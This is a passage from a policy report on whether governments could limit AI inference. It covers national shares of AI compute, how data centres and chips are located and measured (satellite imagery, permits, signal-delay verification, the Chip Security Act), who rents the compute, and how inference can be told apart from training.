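| AI compute acquired, from customs and production data | 2022 to 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |

The estimates in the last two rows use largely separate evidence and agree closely on the United States, which is good reason to trust that figure. They agree less well on China and the rest of the world. Customs data should be more reliable for countries whose companies publish little about their clusters, so 18 per cent is probably the better estimate for the rest of the world.

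Customs records are also limited because they show only where a chip officially went. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this pattern consistent with smuggling. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of China's compute is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, its total could be 1.6 to 2.9 million, or 8 to 15 per cent of the roughly 20 million sold worldwide.

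Other common statistics can mislead because they measure something other than the amount of AI compute in a country. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but most of them were not designed for AI. Ownership figures count chips that Microsoft owns in Ireland as American. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 per cent, but this is a share of power in gigawatts, not of computing speed. Very large sites are even more concentrated than compute as a whole. Epoch AI's list of individual AI data centres had more than 60 sites in July 2026, including some under construction, and *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three were in China.

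These shares limit how much any one government can reduce the world's inference by acting within its own territory. If the United States found and reached every AI chip on its territory and halved the inference there, and no other country made up the difference, the world's inference would fall by about 36 per cent. The same policy in China would reduce it by about 5 per cent, and in all the remaining countries combined by about 9 per cent.

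The calculation assumes that each country's share of inference equals its share of compute, and nobody has published figures that would test this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of how much compute the largest developers use for research, training and inference, but the estimates are totals for each company, not for each country. If the interviewees in the 2024 study were right that providers build their biggest training clusters in the United States and keep some inference near users, the American share of inference is somewhat below 72 per cent. A shortage of chips would raise that share, since providers would use whatever capacity was free, and most of the world's capacity is American.

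A small share of the world's AI compute can be enough for a government that only wants to relieve its own power grid. It is of little use for protecting jobs, because a country with 1 per cent of that compute could switch it all off and see little change in its job market.

The shares could also change quickly, because most of the compute that will be running in 2030 has not been built yet. The United Arab Emirates had three cloud regions in 2023, none with GPUs, which put it in the Compute Desert. By 2026 it was one of only three places where OpenAI would guarantee the location of inference. Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters includes plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with a very rough estimate of 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, about as much compute as the world had bought by the end of 2025. It also lists plans for a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea and 1-gigawatt sites in India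 and France. Projects of this size often end up smaller or later than planned.

Even if many of these projects were built, the United States would probably keep most of the world's AI compute. Europe 2031 assumes that by 2031 China will have about 15 per cent, Europe 5 per cent and the remaining countries 11 per cent, which leaves the United States just under 70 per cent. On those numbers, if every European government halved the inference in its country's data centres, the world total would fall by 2.5 per cent.

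## Finding sites and tracking chips

National totals help a government enforce a limit only if officials also know which buildings the chips are in. Where officials can't make operators report, they depend mainly on intelligence and on the news reports, planning documents and satellite images that journalists and researchers use. Chips can also move after they are sold, so the US Congress has been working since 2025 on a law that would make companies check where exported chips are.

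### How researchers find a data centre

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group builds its list of AI data centres. The search usually starts with a news story, a company announcement, a social media post or a commercial database. A New York Times report, for example, alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew only the county, so they searched satellite images of it for freshly cleared land. There they found large new buildings that matched those at an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. The researchers also find some sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for a Meta building nearby.

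From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by three kinds of equipment found together at data centres. Cooling units with large fans stand on the roof or around the building. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a row along its side. A nearby substation connects the site to the grid. In China the substation is often indoors, so only the cables coming out of it are visible.

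Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, can show land clearing and new buildings. Counting cooling fans requires images at about 30 centimetres per pixel, which cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, a large expense for a volunteer but a very small one for a government.

Permits fill in much of what images can't show. An American data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, because its backup diesel generators pollute. The application lists the generators and their capacity, and it may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Operators often install enough backup to cover the site's peak demand, so the generators' total capacity suggests how much power the site uses. This estimate is becoming less reliable, because many of the largest AI data centres now have much less backup than they would need to run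 at full power. Local governments also differ in what they publish, and outside the United States permits may not be online.

### From cooling units to H100-equivalents

Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system indicates how much power the computers draw. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model estimates a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers then calculate:

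IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the whole site's power demand by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information.

Two more steps lead from power to compute:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × 1.74)

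H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak speed of one chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The factor of 1.74 covers the other parts of the servers, such as memory and networking, and other computing equipment. Epoch AI uses it for chips other than Nvidia's and works out Nvidia's figures from data sheets. The last number is the speed of an H100 in 8-bit operations per second. A building with 79 megawatts of IT power and chips rated at 700 watts would hold about 65,000 chips. That would be about 65,000 H100-equivalents if each chip were as fast as an H100, or 130,000 if each were twice as fast.

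Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a rare chance to check the cooling model. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 30 megawatts per tower. A permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By industry convention, every three gallons per minute removes 4,396 watts of heat, so this flow corresponds to 211.7 megawatts, within 1 per cent of the model's estimate.

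The match confirms the towers' capacity, but not how much computing they cool. Cooling capacity should fall between a building's IT power and its total demand, so 210.5 megawatts would suggest at least 175 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* attributes only 79 megawatts to each building. Google may have installed spare cooling or left room for hotter chips later, and an analyst counting fans can't tell either case from a building full of working computers.

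The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI assumes the same IT power for every building at Omaha, but its estimates of their compute differ by a factor of ten:

| Building | Start of operation | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 304,000 |
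| 5 | July 2028 (forecast) | 79 MW | 401,000 |

Epoch AI rarely knows which chips are inside a building. It usually infers them from what the owner was buying in the quarter before the building opened. If Google replaced the TPUs in the first building with the newest ones, the building's compute could multiply with little change on the outside.

Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power alone to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. The researchers had tuned the model partly on those cases, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying equipment can also make an estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic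 for a building of that size.

Several independent clues narrow the range of estimates for a data centre's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, six sources put each building's total power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

Such estimates are good enough to rank sites by size but too rough for setting a limit, for which officials would need meter readings. Suppose a government ordered a site to run at half its estimated IT power. The actual cut would be 30 per cent if the estimate were 1.4 times too high and 64 per cent if it were 1.4 times too low.

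### Checking companies' statements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with public information about them. Its author had helped annotate images for Epoch AI, so the comparison is not an independent test of Epoch AI's method.

On 15 October 2024 the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna said work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before the announcement shows a marked perimeter and disturbed ground. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image taken 18 days earlier shows that parts of the foundations had not been laid, and the steel frame appears to have been nearing completion only in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The data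 centre's opening date also moved, from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026 for the first phase.

The other site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the capacity of two substations there, 8 and 150 megawatts. A third looked about as large as the 150-megawatt one, so the author inferred that it had the same capacity. The utility later gave a total of 300 megawatts, which supported this inference. Epoch AI's estimates from the cooling equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts.

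Images of Colossus also helped to enforce a rule. Photographs taken from an aeroplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at the site, while the available permits covered 15. Residents complained, and xAI began to remove some of the turbines. By October 2025 a satellite image showed 12, within the 15 that xAI was by then allowed. A regulator could check a limit on generators in the same way, but ordinary images would be of little use for checking a limit on running chips.

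Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, a co-author of the 2024 paper on computing power and AI governance, doubted in late 2024 that satellite images were much use for tracking computing power. They argued that the number, type and power consumption of chips are all hard to determine from images. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that ordinary images can't show chips, but argues that they can verify construction and give a broad idea of capacity. Omaha supports both views, because images were enough to date each building to within a few months, but estimating its compute depended on a guess about Google's purchases.

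According to the Federation of American Scientists, it may not be feasible to find even very large data centres from images without a tip, because many of the buildings look too ordinary. Epoch AI knew which county to search in Mississippi. A government looking for data centres in a country with a controlled press and no public permits would have less to start from, though its intelligence agencies may have better images and other sources.

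### How much of the world's compute the list covers

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its list of sites covered 46 per cent of the AI compute operating worldwide, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. If a government could find only those sites, had authority over all of them and halved their inference, the world's inference would fall by 23 per cent before any leakage. Across the interval, the fall would range from 15 to 40 per cent.

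Most sites on the list are in the United States. Even if all of them were, they would hold only about 64 per cent of American AI compute, because the country has 72 per cent of the world total. So outsiders may be unable to locate a third or more of the AI compute in the country with the best public records. Part of the gap comes from Epoch AI's choice to leave out most data centres that opened before 2024 and to look for the largest ones first.

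The main gap is sites below 100 megawatts. They attract less news coverage, and some are in existing offices or industrial buildings without the rows of equipment that identify a large campus. Epoch AI warns that there are many of them and that together they could hold a significant amount of AI compute. The third building at Omaha holds an estimated 111,000 H100-equivalents but would draw about 95 megawatts in total, so it would fall below this line if it stood alone. A hundred buildings like it would hold about 11 million, more than half of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

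Some treaty proposals would require governments to find far smaller installations. The strictest threshold described earlier, 16 H100s, corresponds to about 22 kilowatts, which a few racks in an office basement could use. Satellites will not find installations that small, so a government would need records of who bought the chips.

### What governments can make operators report

The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report every year to a European database. That is enough power for only about 400 H100s, so the requirement covers nearly every site that matters for AI. Operators report figures including their installed IT power, electricity and water use, and data traffic. They do not have to report how many AI chips they have, because the rule is meant to improve energy efficiency. The public sees only national and EU totals, but the authorities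 receive the figures for each site.

Only about a third of the data centres thought to be above the threshold reported in the first round, which covered 2023. Those that didn't report may be smaller on average, in which case the database covers more than a third of the power. Even so, a government that used this list to choose which sites to throttle would miss many data centres and penalise the operators who had obeyed the law.

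Since 2025, Norway has required data-centre operators that subscribe to more than 0.5 megawatts of electricity to register with its communications authority. The government also wants to know who owns the sites and what services they provide, partly to discourage cryptocurrency mining. This information is closer to what officials would need to limit inference, since it would at least let them distinguish a cloud provider's servers from a bank's own.

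In September 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed collecting the executive order's reports on large clusters every quarter, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. Texas has a narrower register, which requires cryptocurrency mines with a demand above 75 megawatts to report their location, owner and electricity demand. The state can fine mines that don't register.

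Another American attempt failed within weeks. In early 2024 the Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, used an emergency procedure to order 82 cryptocurrency mining companies to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, a judge temporarily blocked the survey, and the agency agreed to destroy the data it had received. The agency could have restarted the survey through the ordinary procedure, which includes public comment and takes months. A government that expects to throttle inference in an emergency should therefore have its register ready beforehand.

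A register for this purpose would need to record the number and type of AI chips at each site. Operators know these figures exactly, and officials could check them against utilities' meter readings and sellers' records. If operators complied, the register would remove most of the uncertainty that outsiders face at sites like Omaha, and a government's knowledge of its own territory could become far better than 46 per cent.

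### Chips that end up somewhere else

A register is accurate only while the chips stay where the operator reported them. The evidence that many chips are moved comes mainly from American export controls, which have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user, and most never enter the United States, so American officials have few chances to inspect them.

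Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's central estimate, given earlier, of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 may well represent a similar number of chips, because some smuggled chips are faster than an H100.

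The lower end of the range has fairly firm support. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and investigative reports alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the trade, though not about its size, from Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. Higher estimates depend on how much smuggling investigators miss. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that it makes a big difference whether 50 or 90 per cent is hidden.

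When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate on 3 December 2026, senators asked him how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that prosecutors suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang did not settle the question, and McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, called his answers "evasive and noncommittal". McGuire, a former National Security Council official, wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to find out how many chips went to each data centre.

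Smuggling on this scale matters more for a limit on China's inference than for a worldwide limit. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute, but only about 3 per cent of all AI compute sold by the end of 2025. A strict limit would give owners a new reason to move chips, so the smuggled share could rise.

American officials already follow exported chips using trade and licence data, tips from industry, intelligence and visits to buyers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that they had also hidden tracking devices in selected shipments. In November 2026 the administration began to require licences for AI chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which gives it a record of the intended buyer. CNAS had suggested going further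 by requiring a notice whenever a controlled chip is exported, re-exported or sold to a new owner. None of these measures shows where a chip is a year after delivery.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Location verification is meant to close that gap. The most discussed method relies on no signal travelling faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* illustrates it with a chip that should be in Malaysia. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity, which many recent GPUs can already produce, and the server measures the round-trip time.

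If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* ÷ 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in fibre given earlier. The real distance is usually shorter, because detours and queues along the cable delay the reply. A cautious regulator could use the speed of light in a vacuum, the absolute limit, which gives 1,500 kilometres. A reply within 10 milliseconds to a server in Kuala Lumpur would rule out mainland China at either speed, since the nearest part of the mainland is about 2,000 kilometres away.

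A reply helps locate a chip only if it is quick. A reply after 60 milliseconds could come from a chip 6,000 kilometres away or from a nearby one on a congested network. A slow reply gives officials a reason to ask questions, but doesn't show that anyone has moved the chip. Replies to several servers narrow the area, since each reply time sets a maximum distance from that server, and the chip must lie within all of the resulting circles.

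Precision depends on having a server nearby, and imprecision matters most near borders. A 1,000-kilometre circle around Paris includes London, Brussels, Frankfurt and Zurich, so a French regulator could not use it to establish that a chip was in France. Even a reply within one millisecond leaves a radius of 100 kilometres, which is more than the distance between Hong Kong and Shenzhen. IAPS, a think tank that helped to develop the idea, accepts in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that the method is much less precise than GPS but considers it precise enough for export controls. GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data centre.

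The method appears to be cheap. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that it would need 100 to 500 new servers near the world's main data centres, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The cost might be lower, because a demonstration with H100s used servers that Google already rents to customers. For comparison, the capital cost of the Omaha site is about $9 billion.

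IAPS also recommends a central register of chips, since a chip's reply is more useful if officials know where the chip is supposed to be. Chips at a site with no outside connection can't reply. For those, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports tracking, points to in-person audits in *The Chip Security Act*.

The system also has to verify which chip is replying. Most proposals use a cryptographic key stored on the chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, instead proposes recognising each GPU by small physical differences in its hardware. In small tests, this method re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs. It is not yet known whether it would work for millions of chips that age and change temperature.

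### How the method compares with inspections

In October 2026 Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published *Tracking AI Chips*, which Tavenner discusses with Feldgoise. They compared five groups of methods: visits by inspectors, inspection of chips that owners mail in, inspection by video, companies' inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation can rely on GPS, on the networks a chip connects to, or on signal delay.

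The researchers judged each method by whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal delay met all four criteria. The other methods did not meet the security criterion, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability. The researchers recommend that the Commerce Department at first let companies choose any method that meets the criteria.

To compare costs, the researchers simulated how many diverted chips each method would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Signal delay found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario. This makes the ranking fairly robust, but the scenarios depend on the researchers' assumptions, because nobody has yet run either method on millions of chips. Feldgoise said that signal delay has serious limitations and that inspections would be a useful supplement, especially to follow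 up a suspicious result.

Location data might help investigators find smuggled chips more than it stops smuggling. Feldgoise and his colleagues expect it to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but say that nobody can know how many smugglers it would deter. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without knowing who is using it. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers, or it could belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. This objection is weaker for a limit on inference that applies to every user in a country, because officials then need to know only whether the chip is in that country.

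### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House of Representatives. The Act would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips they export have not been diverted. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not reply to requests for comment.

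Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It allows either signal delay or periodic audits at the buyer's site, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, argues that audits should be random or at short notice, and points out that the word "periodic" requires neither. The committee also gave the department a year after enactment to require the mechanisms, up from 180 days in the original bill. More advanced mechanisms could take about four years.

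By July 2026 senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). The Megaspeed scandal then increased support for it. On 8 December a senior House Republican released a defence bill that includes chip-tracking requirements, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). A day later, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Congress was on track to pass it within days. If the defence bill becomes law in December 2026 with the committee's deadline unchanged, companies may not have to verify locations until December 2027.

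The act would help a government find chips but not slow them down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause ensuring that the act does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The committee's version would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. It would not cover chips in the United States, which has roughly 72 per cent of the world's AI compute, so American officials could end up with better records of Nvidia chips in Malaysia than of those in Virginia.

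## Who uses a site and whether it is running inference

A register of chips would show what hardware a building holds, but not whose models run on it or whether those models are serving customers. Officials who order a cut without knowing the tenant may slow the wrong company. If they don't know the workload, they can't tell whether the cut will affect customers or research.

### Owners, operators, tenants and model companies

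Amazon's campus in Indiana is one of the sites where the user is clearer. Amazon owns the site and its Trainium chips, and built it for Anthropic. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the campus had a capacity of about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and presumes that Anthropic is the only or main user. The user of Amazon's Mississippi site, which has about 200,000, is less certain. At least one industry analyst says Anthropic uses it too, and Epoch AI thinks that probably nobody else does. Satellite images can't show who uses either site, because the cooling units look the same whoever rents the chips.

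A site's tenants can also change. xAI built the Colossus site in Memphis for its own models, but in 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An official who relied on a 2025 list and ordered a cut at Colossus 1 to slow xAI would have slowed Anthropic's Claude instead.

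Company accounts often don't name the tenant. Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2026 says that a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue came from "one AI research and deployment company" renting from cloud providers. Epoch AI concludes this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

The company that made a model may not control the chips that run it. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, on capacity that may equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI probably can't reassign those chips, and since April 2026 it has received no share of the revenue from them. A limit addressed only to OpenAI could therefore miss them. Anthropic, by contrast, pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to offer Claude, which came to roughly 10 per cent of its total in 2025. A law that limited each company's inference would have to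 specify whether requests made through a cloud provider count against the provider's quota or the model developer's.

### How much compute the leading developers use

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of the compute that five leading developers used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
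| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimates depend heavily on what the companies disclose. OpenAI has said that its data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, which Epoch AI converted into chips by assuming that OpenAI's fleet grew with the same mix of GPUs that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion gave a similar figure, 1.64 million. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because it comes mainly from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. The intervals for Google and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how each company divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest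 of its business.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the 16 million operating at the time. If new chips take six months to enter service instead of three, only about 12 million were operating, and the share rises to about half. Epoch AI concludes that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest, but part of it runs recommender systems, the models that choose advertisements and the posts in an Instagram feed. Outside estimates suggest these systems took about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and runs Gemini models for business customers. Smaller developers and companies that run open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, probably use a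 good deal of compute. Image and video generation, biology and robotics need AI chips too.

A throttle on every AI chip would therefore slow Instagram as well as ChatGPT, while one applied only to the five developers would leave at least half of the world's AI compute unaffected. The developers' share could grow substantially within a few years. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. Within five years they would have about 80 per cent.

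### Why research also consists of running models

AI companies use compute for more than large training runs and serving users. Training runs for released models are a small part of research spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute budget in 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took 22.6 and 12.3 per cent in roughly the following year. The rest went on experiments, models that the companies never released and synthetic data. Producing synthetic data is inference, because one model writes text for another to learn from.

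Reinforcement learning, now a standard part of training, also relies on inference. The developer gives the model a batch of problems, and the model attempts each one several times. A checker scores the attempts, for example by running code the model wrote. The training software then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch. With 500 problems and eight attempts at each, the model writes 4,000 answers before each weight update.

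These attempts, called rollouts, can take up most of the training time. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite earlier measurements of roughly 70 to over 90 per cent of each training step. In their own smaller test with shorter answers, the share was 49 to 58 per cent. Inference can also use most of the chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with up to 1,920 GPUs for training and 8,576 for inference. If a single job used both maximums, 82 per cent of its chips were running the model.

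The same chips can do all these jobs. In an early 2025 text that Atlas Cloud has reposted, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said that all the nodes in its online service answered users during the day, and that some moved to research and training at night, when demand fell. *Avalon-M1*, a 2026 report on training groups of agents, describes a system with no separate fleets, in which every GPU switches between inference and training at shorter intervals.

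A chip can serve customers and generate training data at the same time. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, note that companies install enough chips for their busiest moments, so many are partly idle for much of the day. When they replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs, the chips used 18.9 per cent of their computing capacity on average. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built software that uses the idle capacity to generate training data (rollouts) and gives way when customers need the chip. Training throughput rose by a factor of 1.3 to 3.3, and customers' requests still met their response-time targets. An inspector could not classify a GPU used this way as solely for research or solely for customers.

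### What a company could give up first

This flexibility weakens a throttle aimed at customer inference, which answers users' requests. Epoch AI says, based on reported figures, that OpenAI split its compute in 2025 roughly evenly between research and inference for its products. If a government halved the power to all of OpenAI's data centres, the company could stop its research and use the remaining capacity to keep all its customer inference running.

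More generally, let *s* be the share of a company's compute that serves customers, and let *k* be the share of its total compute that the government removes. If the company protects its customers for as long as it can, the fraction of customer inference it loses is

(*k* − (1 − *s*)) ÷ *s*

or zero if that is negative. For a company with an even split, a cut of 50 per cent removes no customer inference, a cut of 60 per cent removes a fifth and a cut of 75 per cent removes half.

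Anthropic could have lost an even larger share of its compute, about 60 per cent, before it had to turn any customers away. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Customers therefore accounted for about 40 per cent of this spending. These are shares of spending, which match shares of computing power only roughly.

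The formula gives the worst case for the government. A company might restrict free accounts rather than stop all its research, because without research its competitors would soon have better models. It also can't always move customers to its research chips, which may be in a country where a customer's contract does not allow processing, or in a cluster whose software would take time to change over. But a company that expected the limit to last only a few weeks would have little reason to turn away paying customers.

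Whether this defeats the policy depends on what the policy is for. A government worried about dangerous future models might welcome a halt to research. A government that wants to protect call-centre workers would gain almost nothing at first, though the next, more capable model would arrive later.

### Records of who is using the chips

The operator's own records are the easiest place to start. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) draws on the privacy policies of large and small cloud providers and on interviews with six of them. Providers already record which hardware each customer rents and for how long, because they bill for it, and customers can hardly falsify these records. Providers also measure power use and network traffic to keep their machines working properly, but they normally can't look at a customer's code or data.

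Billing records are enough to calculate the most computing a tenant could have done, which is the number of chips times their peak speed times the rental time. A tenant with 10,000 H100s for 30 days could have done at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations at 16-bit precision. Chips rarely run at their peak, so the true figure is lower. The total covers all the tenant's work and doesn't show how much was research and how much was serving users.

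Officials also need to know who the tenant really is, since a company could rent through subsidiaries or intermediaries. Banks must verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and in early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar rules for American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. Providers would have had to identify all their foreign customers and report those that trained very large models. The reporting requirement came from the now-revoked executive order. Critics said that identifying all foreign customers would do little against cyberattacks, intrude on privacy and drive business abroad. The proposal did not cover American customers, who rent much of the capacity that an American throttle would target.

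Heim and colleagues consider identification feasible for large tenants, because so few companies rent tens of thousands of AI chips that a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, including its ultimate owners. Customers can still forge documents. If the operator and the model company are the same firm, as at Google's own sites, there is no independent provider to do the checking. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest protection for whistleblowers or direct inspections.

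A cloud provider may know that Anthropic rents a building without knowing how many tokens Anthropic sells to a particular hospital. The model company's usage records contain that figure. Ansari rates per-request token counts, account identification and region logs as deployable now, because the large providers already use them commercially. The region logs show where a provider routed a request, but not which chip ran it. Ansari rates measuring each request's electricity use as speculative, because none of the providers in the review offers it.

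Token records are probably the best evidence of customer inference. Because companies charge by the token, an auditor could compare the records with revenue. But tokens for free users are not invoiced, and a company under a limit would have reason to under-report them. Ansari's ratings assume an honest provider, and none of the twenty methods reviewed was adequate against a state-level operator determined to deceive.

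### Telling workloads apart by their physical traces

If officials don't trust the records, they can look for signs of the workload in the hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes numerical precision as an unreliable sign. Some people expect training to use more digits than inference, but developers have trained large models on 8-bit numbers, and DeepSeek says its service used the same precision as its training. Changes to the weights in a chip's memory may be a better sign, because training keeps rewriting them. The 2025 report says such a check could be ready within three years.

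Measurements of power use have produced the most detailed results. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a later relative of the H100, and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. The weight updates during training were especially easy to recognise. But attaching the sensor requires physical access to the hardware, and the models had at most 21 billion parameters, far fewer than the trillion in Kimi K2.6.

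A meter for the whole building would be much easier to install. During a large training run, chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second, so the site's electricity use has a regular rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because requests continually join and leave the batch. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the rhythm as it drifts. In tests using only simulated data, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms for 1 per cent of inference workloads. It needs only two meter readings a second, but other equipment with a similar cycle could set off the alarm.

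Both methods were designed for treaties that restrict training, and they could catch an operator who secretly trained a model while claiming to serve customers. A government that wants to limit customer inference has a harder problem, because a rollout is also inference. Gholipour and colleagues note that developers generate rollouts with the same software they use for deployment. A power meter might well put a chatbot and a research experiment in the same class, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not record reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 review, warns that even training and inference may become harder to separate, and notes that classification works only while the two leave different traces.

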